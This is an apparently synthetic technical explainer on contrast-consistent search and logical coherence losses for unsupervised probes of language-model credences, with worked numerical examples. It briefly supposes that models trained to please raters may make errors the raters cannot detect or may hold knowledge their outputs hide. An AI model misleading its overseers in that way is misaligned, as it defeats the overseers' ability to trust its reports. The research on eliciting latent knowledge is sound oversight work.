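# Logical constraints beyond negation for unsupervised probes of a language model's credences

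## What does contrast-consistent search do, and what does it leave open?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022), extracts yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal computations without using human labels or the model's output text. It relies on one law of logic, that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. CCS searches the model's internals for something that obeys this law, in the hope that it is the model's representation of truth. But many things unrelated to truth also obey the law, so researchers have proposed adding the laws that govern "and", "or", "if" and conditional probability.

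Researchers look inside a model because its output is an unreliable guide to the information it holds. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. People also cannot supply correct labels for questions they cannot answer.

### Activations, probes and credences

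A language model processes text in small units called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers who want a summary of a whole text usually take the activation at the last token, since by then the model has processed everything before it.

A probe is a small classifier that maps an activation to a number between 0 and 1. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to bring the total into that range. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far along that direction a text's activation lies. A feature is any property of a text that a probe can recover in this way, such as its sentiment, its language, whether it ends in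 a particular word, or perhaps whether it is true.

Ordinary probes learn their weights from labelled examples, whereas CCS uses the laws of probability as its training signal. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8, for example, should have a credence of 0.2 in no rain. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes the hypothesis behind CCS as follows. If a language model represents knowledge, it probably does so as credences that follow the laws of probability, and a probe whose outputs follow those laws may have found them.

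### The method, step by step

CCS turns each yes-no question in a list into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other opposite labels also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still uses this construction, but with statements instead of questions, as in "Cats are mammals. Yes". Below, x⁺ is the first text in a pair, x⁻ is the second, and φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) are their activations.

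The two texts differ in two ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No"; one is true and the other false. A probe that merely detected the final word would give perfectly opposite answers on every pair and would be useless. To get rid of it, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts to get μ⁺, averages those of all the "No" texts to get μ⁻, and subtracts each mean from its own half:

a⁺ = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  a⁻ = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

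Both halves now centre on zero, and the constant gap between "Yes" texts and "No" texts has gone. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they regard as inessential.) The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, with weights θ and constant b:

p⁺ = σ(θ·a⁺ + b)  and  p⁻ = σ(θ·a⁻ + b)

Training adjusts θ and b to make a loss as small as possible. The loss has two terms, which CCS adds together and averages over all pairs:

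consistency term = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence term = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. On its own, it has a trivial solution, a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text. The confidence term penalises this probe because the term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. A probe that outputs zero for every text would minimise the confidence term, but the consistency term penalises it. Burns and colleagues train from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

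After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same quantity, the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

p̄ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

and answers "Yes" when p̄ exceeds 0.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "Yes" texts in a dataset have an average reading of 3.0 along the direction θ and the "No" texts an average of −3.0, while the two texts about cats read 5.2 and −4.4. Subtracting the means leaves 2.2 and −1.4. With b = 0, the sigmoid turns these into p⁺ = 0.90 and p⁻ = 0.20. The consistency term is (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.20² = 0.04, so the loss on this pair is 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both texts would have a loss of 0.25. The averaged answer is ½(0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85, so the probe answers "Yes".

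Reversing the sign of every weight changes the readings to −2.2 and 1.4 and the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.80. The averaged answer drops to 0.15, which means that cats are not mammals. The consistency term is still 0.01, but the confidence term falls to 0.10² = 0.01, so the wrong answer has the lower loss, 0.02. This advantage is an accident of the formula, which lowers the loss for a probability near 0 but not for one near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring, which gives both probes a loss of exactly 0.02.

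Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has a sign ambiguity, meaning that it cannot tell a truth feature from a falsehood feature. Flipping the signs of a linear probe's weights and constant turns every probability p into 1 − p. No constraint about negation alone can detect this change, because "exactly one of these is true" and "exactly one of these is false" are the same condition. Burns and colleagues used labels to resolve the ambiguity, scoring each probe under both signs and reporting the higher accuracy. They also described a way to do without labels in principle. If two statements land in different clusters, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false and their disjunction true. The cluster that contains the conjunction is then the false one. Their reported accuracies do not use this method. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges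 and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also chose the sign that best separated true from false on labelled data.

### How well it works, and which term does the work

Across ten question-answering datasets and five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the same models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and 83.7 percent for a supervised probe. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8. The unfamiliar input may have caused the drop, since a prefix of correct answers had similar effects, so the result doesn't show that the model still represented the right answers while knowingly giving wrong ones.

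These accuracies don't show how much of the success comes from the law of negation. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this by training probes on Llama-2-7b with one term of the loss removed at a time, using five datasets on which ordinary CCS does well. Probes trained with only the confidence term averaged between 81 and 100 percent accuracy, depending on the dataset, while those trained with only the consistency term averaged between 60 and 70 percent. Blocking the trivial solution by other means did not restore the accuracy lost by removing the confidence term, so that term must do more than prevent the trivial solution.

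Their explanation is that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a linear probe outputs probabilities near 0 or 1 only when the readings along its direction are large. In a dataset of contrast pairs, where the texts in each pair are nearly identical apart from the answer, truth is often one of those directions. With the consistency term alone, the probe can settle on a direction along which the activations hardly vary, and the probabilities in each pair then sum to about one simply because both are near 0.5.

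Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, derive the same link from a short identity. Let X and Y be the readings of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Normalisation makes both average to zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms grow when readings are large, which the confidence term rewards. The last grows when X and Y have opposite signs, as the consistency term requires. A low CCS loss is thus closely related to a high variance in the differences between paired activations, and principal component analysis, which finds directions of high variance without using any logical constraints, performs almost as well as CCS. Any further logical law added to the loss has to compete with this tendency to pick out whatever feature is most prominent.

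### Any labelling of the questions will do

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about how little the loss constrains a probe's answers. The first takes any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question and defines a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The averaged answer is ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½[h + h] = h. So for every yes-no labelling of the questions, there is a probe that achieves the best possible loss and reproduces that labelling.

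The rule can be arbitrary. For example, let h be 1 when a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. The probe then answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?", which has fourteen letters, and "No" to both "Do fish fly?", which has nine, and "Is grass blue?", which has eleven. All three answers are right, but the probe also answers "No" to "Can birds fly?", which has eleven letters, and that answer is wrong. The loss is zero on all four questions. Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings, and each can be produced by a probe with zero loss, though only one labelling is correct.

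A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches them. The second theorem covers probes with intermediate outputs. Let p be any probe, f the yes-no answers it gives, and g any other set of answers. We can build a new probe that keeps p's outputs where f and g agree, and replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ where they disagree. The new probe gives the answers g and has the same loss as p. The paper writes this probe as p ⊕ (f ⊕ g), where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a extends "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both) to numbers between 0 and 1.

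The proof shows that the replacement leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. The consistency term equals (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², and the replacement turns the bracket into 1 − p⁺ − p⁻, which has the same square. The symmetric confidence term depends only on the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the replacement only reorders those four numbers. In the earlier example about cats, outputs of 0.90 and 0.20 became 0.10 and 0.80, and the loss stayed at 0.02. With the original confidence term the loss changed, which is why the second theorem needs the symmetric one. The theorem allows each question to flip independently of the rest, and sign ambiguity is the special case in which every question flips at once.

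Both theorems concern the existence of probes. As Farquhar and colleagues stress, they do not show that training finds such a probe or that a linear probe can express it. A linear probe can reproduce the even-letters rule on new questions only if the model's activations encode the parity of the letter count along some direction, and there is little reason to expect that. (It might still fit the rule on a small training set, because activations often have more dimensions than the dataset has texts, but the fit would not carry over to new questions.) A feature is admissible if it satisfies every constraint in the loss, whether or not it is the model's belief. The serious rivals to truth are the other admissible features that the model encodes. Which admissible feature a probe finds, among those it can express, depends on the features' prominence, the prompt and the optimiser, and none of these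 is guaranteed to favour truth.

### Banana and shed

To test whether training does find such rivals, Farquhar and colleagues built one into a set of film reviews from the IMDb dataset. For each review they wrote the usual pair of texts about its sentiment, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then added one more word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the random starting weights.

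The probes classified the reviews well without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50 percent, which is chance. Many of the probes instead predicted with 100 percent accuracy whether the text ended in "Banana" or "Shed". Results varied across other models and datasets. T5-11B, a smaller model, showed much the same pattern on film reviews, at lower accuracies. A version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions was less affected by the extra word, though some of its CCS probes still detected the word.

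The random word is the same in both halves of a pair, so a probe that detected "Shed" would output 1 and 1, or 0 and 0, making the consistency term as large as possible. The probe must therefore have learned something else that still lets the averaged answer recover the word. Three candidate probes would score the four kinds of text as follows.

| Text ends in | Detects "Shed" | Detects "positive" | Detects exactly one of "Shed" and "negative" |
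|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| positive. Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The "Shed" detector violates consistency on every pair. The "positive" detector has zero loss, but normalisation removes it because its output is constant within each half of the data. The exclusive or of the random word and the answer word also has zero loss, and normalisation does not remove it, because it is 1 on half of the texts and 0 on the other half within both the "positive" and the "negative" texts. Its averaged answer is ½(1 + 1) = 1 on every "Shed" pair and ½(0 + 0) = 0 on every "Banana" pair. It is the probe of the first theorem, with the random word as the rule h.

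A stronger normalisation that removed every exclusive-or of the answer word with another feature would not help, because it would also remove truth. "The sentiment is positive" is true of a good review and false of a bad one, so a text is true when either the review is good or the answer word is "negative", but not both.

A linear probe can learn an exclusive or only if the activations provide a separate direction for it. If the four kinds of text are placed at the corners of a square, with the random word on one axis and the answer word on the other, the two texts that should score 1 sit at opposite corners, and no straight line divides them from the other two. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that language models do represent such combinations along separate directions, and they work out what happens to them when the dataset average is subtracted. The difference between the two activations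 in a pair contains a part that depends on both the answer word and the random word. This part is D₁ for pairs with one random word and D₂ for pairs with the other, so the average contains ½(D₁ + D₂). Subtracting the average leaves ½(D₁ − D₂) on the first set of pairs and −½(D₁ − D₂) on the second, which distinguishes the two random words. This contrast vanishes only if D₁ = D₂, meaning that the random word does not affect how the model encodes the answer word.

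Laurito and colleagues group the pairs into clusters by the average of each pair's two activations, which tends to put all the "Banana" pairs together. They then normalise within each cluster, which removes the unwanted part, since it is constant within a cluster. On the model Mistral-7B, ordinary CCS scored 0.53 on reviews with random words, and the clustered version scored 0.77. A supervised probe reached 0.94, so the activations did contain the sentiment. The method cleans the data before training and adds no logical constraints to the loss. Laurito and colleagues say it also cannot separate knowledge from simulated knowledge, meaning the opinions a model represents on behalf of someone else.

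Few real datasets contain examples that end in "Banana", which limits what the experiment can show about ordinary use. Canavan and colleagues tried subtler distractions on a wider range of methods, including CCS. They altered solutions to school mathematics problems by adding punctuation, changing the tense or having a character agree with one of the solutions. They found that performance suffered more when the added feature was more prominent. Most methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when prompted about factual accuracy. None of the methods was reliable across their datasets.

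Burns and colleagues had already listed "additional consistency constraints" as a possible improvement to CCS, and the theorems suggest why these could matter. A probe's answer to each question can flip independently because no term in the loss connects the answers to different questions. A constraint on "and" would connect them. If the random words led a probe to label two statements false and their conjunction true, the probe would violate this constraint even if it satisfied the one on negation. Farquhar and colleagues expected richer constraints to rule out trivial distractors like "Banana" and "Shed", but doubted that such constraints would identify a model's own knowledge. It remains unclear how many of the features that satisfy the negation constraint would fail additional logical constraints.

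## Which laws link compound statements to their parts, and how do they become a loss?

A compound statement links statements that the negation constraint leaves separate. Someone who accepts "Lima is larger than Bogotá" and "Lima is older than Bogotá" but rejects "Lima is larger and older than Bogotá" has made a mistake, whatever the facts about the two cities. Truth tables define such mistakes for true/false labels. But probes output probabilities, and the probabilities of two statements do not determine the probability of their conjunction, so the laws for credences take more care to state.

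### Coherent credences

Let A be "Lima is larger than Bogotá" and B be "Lima is older than Bogotá". There are four possible truth assignments: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is true. Each assignment has a weight of zero or more, and the four weights sum to one. The probability of any statement built from A and B is the total weight of the assignments that make it true. The table shows an example with invented weights.

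| Truth assignment | Weight | A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A true | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B true | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither true | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

A set of credences is coherent if some choice of weights reproduces all of them. The four credences in the bottom row are coherent because the weights in the table reproduce them. If the credence in "A and B" were 0.60 while the credence in B stayed at 0.55, no weights could reproduce both, since every assignment that makes "A and B" true also makes B true.

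*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes coherence as the extension of logical consistency to probabilities. It credits Gaifman (1964) with showing that coherent probabilities are a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to label sentences true or false. *On probability and logic* (Sernadas, Rasga and Sernadas, 2017) likewise shows that, for statements built with "not", "and", "or" and "if", giving probabilities to statements is equivalent to giving them to truth assignments. A plain true-or-false labelling is the special case in which one truth assignment has all the weight.

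### Three conditions, and two more

Twenty atomic statements have more than a million truth assignments, so searching for suitable weights soon becomes impractical. Conditions on the credences themselves are easier to put into a loss. Three of them come close to defining coherence:

- Every tautology, meaning a statement that is true under all assignments, has probability 1.
- Every contradiction, meaning a statement that is false under all assignments, has probability 0.
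- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), for all statements A and B. This is the additivity law.

The theorem that these conditions are equivalent to coherence comes from a draft paper on probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the draft in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), and *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the proof.

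Coherent credences meet the conditions because every truth assignment makes a tautology true, none makes a contradiction true, and the assignments that make A true divide into those that also make B true and those that do not. To prove the converse for two atomic statements, A and B, let the weights of the four assignments be the credences in "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither A nor B". Applying additivity to a tautology, first with A and then with B, shows that these weights sum to one. Applying it to any statement S splits P(S) into four parts, one for each assignment. Each part equals the assignment's weight if the assignment makes S true, and otherwise it is the credence in a contradiction, which is zero. P(S) is therefore the total weight of the assignments that make S true, as coherence requires.

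For a language with infinitely many sentences, the proof builds a random list by taking the sentences in order and adding either the sentence or its negation at each step. Each option is chosen with its probability under P, conditional on the list so far. The finished list is a complete and consistent labelling, and it contains any given sentence S with probability P(S).

Both proofs assume that "A and B" and "B and A" have the same probability, which is not one of the three conditions. In the discussion below the walkthrough, several readers tried and failed to derive this from the conditions, and the walkthrough's author came to doubt that the conditions suffice. A counterexample shows that they do not. Suppose we use one set of weights for A and every conjunction that begins with A, and a different set for B and every conjunction that begins with B. Additivity still holds, because it compares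 A only with "A and B" and "A and not B", which both begin with A. "A and B" could then have probability 0.2 and "B and A" probability 0.4, with all three conditions satisfied.

One reader proposed adding a rule that logically equivalent statements have equal probability. This rule closes the gap and makes the condition on contradictions redundant. If C is a contradiction, then "C and C" and "C and not C" are both equivalent to C. Additivity then gives P(C) = 2P(C), so P(C) is zero.

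The proofs also assume that no weight is negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) makes this a separate axiom. Its other axioms are that tautologies have probability 1 and that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B cannot both be true. From these it derives that equivalent statements have equal probability.

A probe with a sigmoid output satisfies non-negativity on every sentence in its dataset, because a sigmoid never outputs a negative number. But the probe can easily give "A and B" and "B and A" different probabilities, because the model processes words in order and its activations for the two sentences will differ. A loss meant to enforce coherence therefore needs a term such as [P(A and B) − P(B and A)]².

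### The laws that follow

The law for negation is additivity applied to the tautology "A or not A". The tautology has probability 1, and A and "not A" are mutually exclusive, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

The sum rule for "or" follows from counting weights. P(A) includes the weights of "both" and "only A", and P(B) includes those of "both" and "only B". Adding them counts "both" twice, so

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

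In the table, 0.65 + 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.95.

No such equation gives the probability of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B alone, but there are limits on it. By additivity, P(A) is P(A and B) plus something that is at least zero, so a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. By the sum rule, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) is a probability and so cannot exceed 1. Together these give

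max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Every value in this range is coherent. Given P(A), P(B) and P(A and B), we can find the four weights by subtraction, and none is negative as long as the bounds hold. If A and B have credences of 0.65 and 0.55, their conjunction can have any probability from 0.20 to 0.55.

If A entails B, then "A and not B" is a contradiction and has probability zero. Additivity then gives P(A) = P(A and B), which is at most P(B), so

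P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A entails B

"The Eiffel Tower is between 300 and 350 metres tall" can never be more probable than "The Eiffel Tower is between 200 and 400 metres tall", because the first statement entails the second. When two statements entail each other, neither can be more probable than the other, so their probabilities are equal.

A similar law applies to longer arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Suppes (1966) and Adams. A statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The lower bound on a conjunction is a special case of this law, because A and B together entail "A and B". If A and B each have an uncertainty of 0.1, their conjunction has an uncertainty of at most 0.2.

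No algorithm can compute credences that always obey these laws. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that coherent credences over a language rich enough to describe computer programs must give probability 1 to every theorem, including every true statement about what a program will output. Such credences represent what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. We can therefore expect coherence from a language model only where the logical relation between sentences is easy to see, as when one sentence joins two others with "and".

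### Finding a concept by its relations

In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Kaarel Hänni and five colleagues proposed a general way of turning laws like these into losses for probes. They wanted to find a concept inside a model from the relations it satisfies instead of from labelled examples. They compared this to Ramsification, a philosophical method for giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. Suppose a theory includes the claims that electrons have charge and cause lightning. Under Ramsification, "electron" and "charge" mean whatever makes the theory as close to true as possible.

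Most theories are also true under some very contrived interpretations. Hänni and colleagues hope to avoid these by considering only features that a trained model has learned, reasoning that a model learns features because they are useful.

Their recipe starts with an equation that the concept should satisfy on a small group of texts. The researcher moves every term to one side and squares the result. For negation, this gives (1 − P(A) − P(not A))², which is the consistency term of CCS. The loss is the sum of these squares over all the groups of texts and all the laws, with a chosen weight for each law. Properties that are not equations need other kinds of terms. For instance, the researcher can subtract a feature's variance from the loss to keep the feature from being constant. Finally, the researcher looks for other natural features that would also have a low loss, and adds laws that the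 concept obeys but those features violate.

They applied the recipe to truth in two versions. The first labels statements true or false and requires that exactly one of each statement and its negation is true, that the axioms of logic are true, and that the true statements are closed under the rules of inference. With a suitable set of axioms, propositional logic needs only one such rule, modus ponens, which derives Q from P and "if P then Q". The axioms supply the rest. For example, one axiom can be "if A, then if B, then A and B". When A and B are both true, two uses of modus ponens make "A and B" true, as the truth table for "and" requires. Any labelling that meets these requirements comes from a truth assignment.

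To turn modus ponens into a loss, Hänni and colleagues restate it as the claim that at least one of P, "if P then Q" and "not Q" is false. Writing t for the probe's output, they get

min( t(P), t(if P then Q), 1 − t(Q) ) = 0

The recipe then squares the left-hand side. The formula is right when every output is 0 or 1. The researchers could think of several ways to extend the rule to values in between, but had no principled way to choose. The minimum is too strict for credences. Suppose P and "if P then Q" each have probability 0.9 and Q has probability 0.8. These credences are coherent, since Q's uncertainty of 0.2 does not exceed the premises' combined uncertainty of 0.2, but the minimum is 0.2, so the loss is 0.04.

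The second version treats the outputs as probabilities and requires coherence, using the three conditions of the theorem. This removes the arbitrary choice, because additivity is already an equation between numbers. Its loss term is

[P(A) − P(A and B) − P(A and not B)]²

with further terms that push tautologies to 1 and contradictions to 0. For conditional probabilities they suggest adding Bayes' rule.

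At the time of the post, they had run no experiments on the extended versions. They worried that with too few laws the search may settle on some other feature, and that with too many it may look for something that does not exist in the model, since the model's concept of truth may not obey every law of logic. They were also unsure whether a model interprets connectives as logicians do, and suggested starting with a small set of unambiguous sentences, such as conjunctions and disjunctions of claims that a famous building's height lies between two values.

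### Losses that fit credences

Applying the losses to the same numbers shows most clearly how they differ. Suppose a probe outputs 0.7 for "Lima is larger than Bogotá" (A), 0.6 for "Lima is older than Bogotá" (B), 0.2 for "A and B" and 0.9 for "A or B".

Additivity in its basic form needs the sentence "A and not B", which is not among the four. The sum rule follows from additivity and uses exactly these four sentences. Its squared error is

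[P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)]² = (0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.9)² = 0.04

A squared error of zero does not guarantee coherence. If the probe gave 0.7 to A, 0.6 to B, and 0.65 to both "A and B" and "A or B", the sum rule would hold exactly, because 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.65 + 0.65. But "A and B" would then be more probable than B, and "B and not A" would need a probability of 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05. Adding "B and not A" to the dataset would expose the problem, because the probe's output for that sentence cannot be negative and so could not satisfy P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A).

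A penalty for leaving the bounds solves the same problem without extra sentences. The penalty is the square of the amount by which P(A and B) falls below max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) or rises above min(P(A), P(B)). Here the bounds are 0.3 and 0.6, and the output of 0.2 is too low by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.01. The corresponding bounds for "A or B" are 0.7 and 1, and its output of 0.9 lies between them. This penalty is weak on its own, because raising "A and B" to 0.3 would reduce the penalty to zero even though the sum rule would then require "A or B" to have probability 1 instead of 0.9.

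*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) combines the equations and the bounds into one number by measuring how far the probe's outputs are from the nearest coherent set of credences. In the example, the nearest set under squared distance is 0.65, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.95, the bottom row of the table of weights. Each output moves by 0.05, so the squared distance is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. For the outputs 0.7, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.65, which satisfy the sum rule but are still incoherent, the squared distance is 0.0025.

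For a single statement and its negation, the same method gives half the consistency term of CCS, so CCS already measures distance from coherence in the simplest case. Hess and Levine propose replacing the consistency term with this distance for any set of related statements. The logical relations between the statements determine which credences are coherent, so the researcher does not have to choose which laws to include or how to weight them. However, every evaluation of the loss requires solving a small optimisation problem.

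A theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine restate, gives a reason to care about this distance. Suppose the penalty for each credence is its squared difference from the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Replacing incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones then lowers the total penalty whatever the facts are. In the example, the correction uses no facts about Lima or Bogotá, but it lowers the total penalty for the probe's four outputs in every case: from 0.90 to 0.89 if Lima is both larger and older, from 0.50 to 0.49 if it is only larger, from 0.70 to 0.69 if it is only older, and from 1.70 to 1.69 if it is neither.

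The theorem holds for a whole family of penalties, each with its own measure of distance. One of these is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a coherent credence p and an output q is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The divergence penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more than errors near 0.5. Outputs of 0.55 for a statement and 0.55 for its negation sum to 1.1 instead of 1, as do outputs of 0.95 and 0.15, so the CCS consistency term is 0.01 for both pairs. Under the divergence, the loss is about 0.01 for the first pair and about 0.03 for the second.

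### Losses that fit only truth values

A tempting shortcut is to multiply. In a truth table, the value of "A and B" is the product of the values of A and B, which suggests the loss

[P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)]²

and, for "or",

[P(A or B) − P(A) − P(B) + P(A)P(B)]²

In the running example, the product is 0.42, and the two terms are (0.2 − 0.42)² = 0.0484 and (0.9 − 0.88)² = 0.0004, which sum to 0.0488.

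The product rule, P(A and B) = P(A)P(B), is exact when either credence is 0 or 1. If P(A) = 1, the lower and upper bounds on the conjunction are both P(B), which is also the product. If P(A) = 0, both bounds and the product are 0. Between these extremes, the rule holds only if A and B are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change the probability of the other.

If A is "The coin lands heads" and B is "The coin lands tails" for one toss of a fair coin, each has probability 0.5, "A and B" has probability 0, and "A or B" has probability 1. These are the only reasonable credences, but the product rule gives 0.25 for the conjunction and 0.75 for the disjunction, so it assigns them a loss of 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. If B is instead "The coin does not land tails", which is equivalent to A, both credences are still 0.5 but the conjunction has probability 0.5. If A and B were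 about two separate coins, it would be 0.25. The same pair of credences is therefore compatible with three different probabilities for "A and B", and no formula that uses only P(A) and P(B) can produce all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tarski and Adams rejected treating probabilities as generalised truth values for this reason.

The product rule's error can be no larger than the distance between the bounds on the conjunction, which equals the smallest of P(A), P(B), 1 − P(A) and 1 − P(B). When both credences are 0.99, the conjunction's probability lies between 0.98 and 0.99, and the product, 0.9801, is close enough. The rule is therefore a reasonable approximation for a probe that is almost certain about everything. When a model is uncertain about related statements, a loss based on the rule rewards incorrect credences. A probe that assigned probability 1 to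 the coin landing heads would lower its loss from 0.125 to zero.

Semantic loss, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2018, has a similar limitation. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, use it to fine-tune a language model on rules such as "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal". The loss considers every way of labelling the statements in a rule, calculates the probability of each labelling by multiplying the model's probabilities as if the statements were independent, and adds up the probabilities of the labellings that obey the rule. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. For the daffodil, the only labelling that breaks the rule makes "flower" true and "mortal" false, so with F for "flower" and M for "mortal",

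loss = −ln[1 − P(F)(1 − P(M))]

If P(F) = 0.9 and P(M) = 0.6, the forbidden labelling has probability 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.64 = 0.45. The loss should be positive here, since something can't be less likely to be mortal than to be a flower. Reversing the two credences makes them coherent, but the loss is still −ln 0.94 = 0.06. A penalty based on the entailment law, such as [max(0, P(F) − P(M))]², would be 0.09 in the first case and zero in the second.

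For the four sentences about Lima, the third label must be the conjunction of the first two, and the fourth must be their disjunction. Four of the sixteen labellings obey this rule, one for each assignment of truth values to the first two sentences. With the outputs 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, these four labellings have probabilities 0.0756, 0.2016, 0.1296 and 0.0096. The probabilities sum to 0.4164, and the loss is 0.88.

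Calanzone and colleagues got good results by fine-tuning with semantic loss. Initially, the answers of Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, satisfied 83 percent of the test rules whose "if" part it classified as true. Training on rules and facts about other animals and plants raised this to 99 percent. However, a model can satisfy "if it is a flower, it is mortal" by classifying nothing as a flower, so the training also used labels, in the form of facts known to be true that were attached to the rules. A probe trained without labels would not have this safeguard.

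The next table applies each loss to four sets of outputs. The "inference rules" row extends the minimum used by Hänni and colleagues to six rules for "and" and "or": A and B together imply "A and B", "A and B" implies each of its parts, each part implies "A or B", and "A or B" implies that A and B are not both false. The losses have different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

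| Outputs for A, B, "A and B", "A or B" | Lima: 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 | Fair coin: 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1 | Constant: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Certain: 1, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule, squared error | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance outside the bounds, squared | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared distance to nearest coherent credences | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product rule | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Inference rules | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
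| Semantic loss | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |

None of the six losses penalizes the certain answers. The last three penalize the coin, and the product rule gives it a higher loss than the incoherent outputs about Lima. Only the first three therefore suit a search for credences. The others test for certainty as well as logic, and they favor a feature close to a true-or-false label.

### Does the confidence term still have a purpose?

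The first three losses are also zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, the trivial solution that the confidence term of CCS exists to prevent. These outputs are coherent for the four sentences because someone could believe that A and B are equivalent and equally likely to be true or false. If "A and not B" is added to the dataset, additivity can rule out the constant probe without a confidence term. The probe outputs 0.5 for that sentence too, but additivity then requires 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25.

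But a slightly less trivial probe still satisfies the constraints. If each of the four truth assignments has a weight of one quarter, every atomic statement has probability 0.5, every conjunction of two different atomic statements 0.25 and every disjunction 0.75. These credences are coherent, and a probe could produce them by detecting the connective in a sentence, without any information about cities or coins. Some pressure towards confident answers is therefore still useful.

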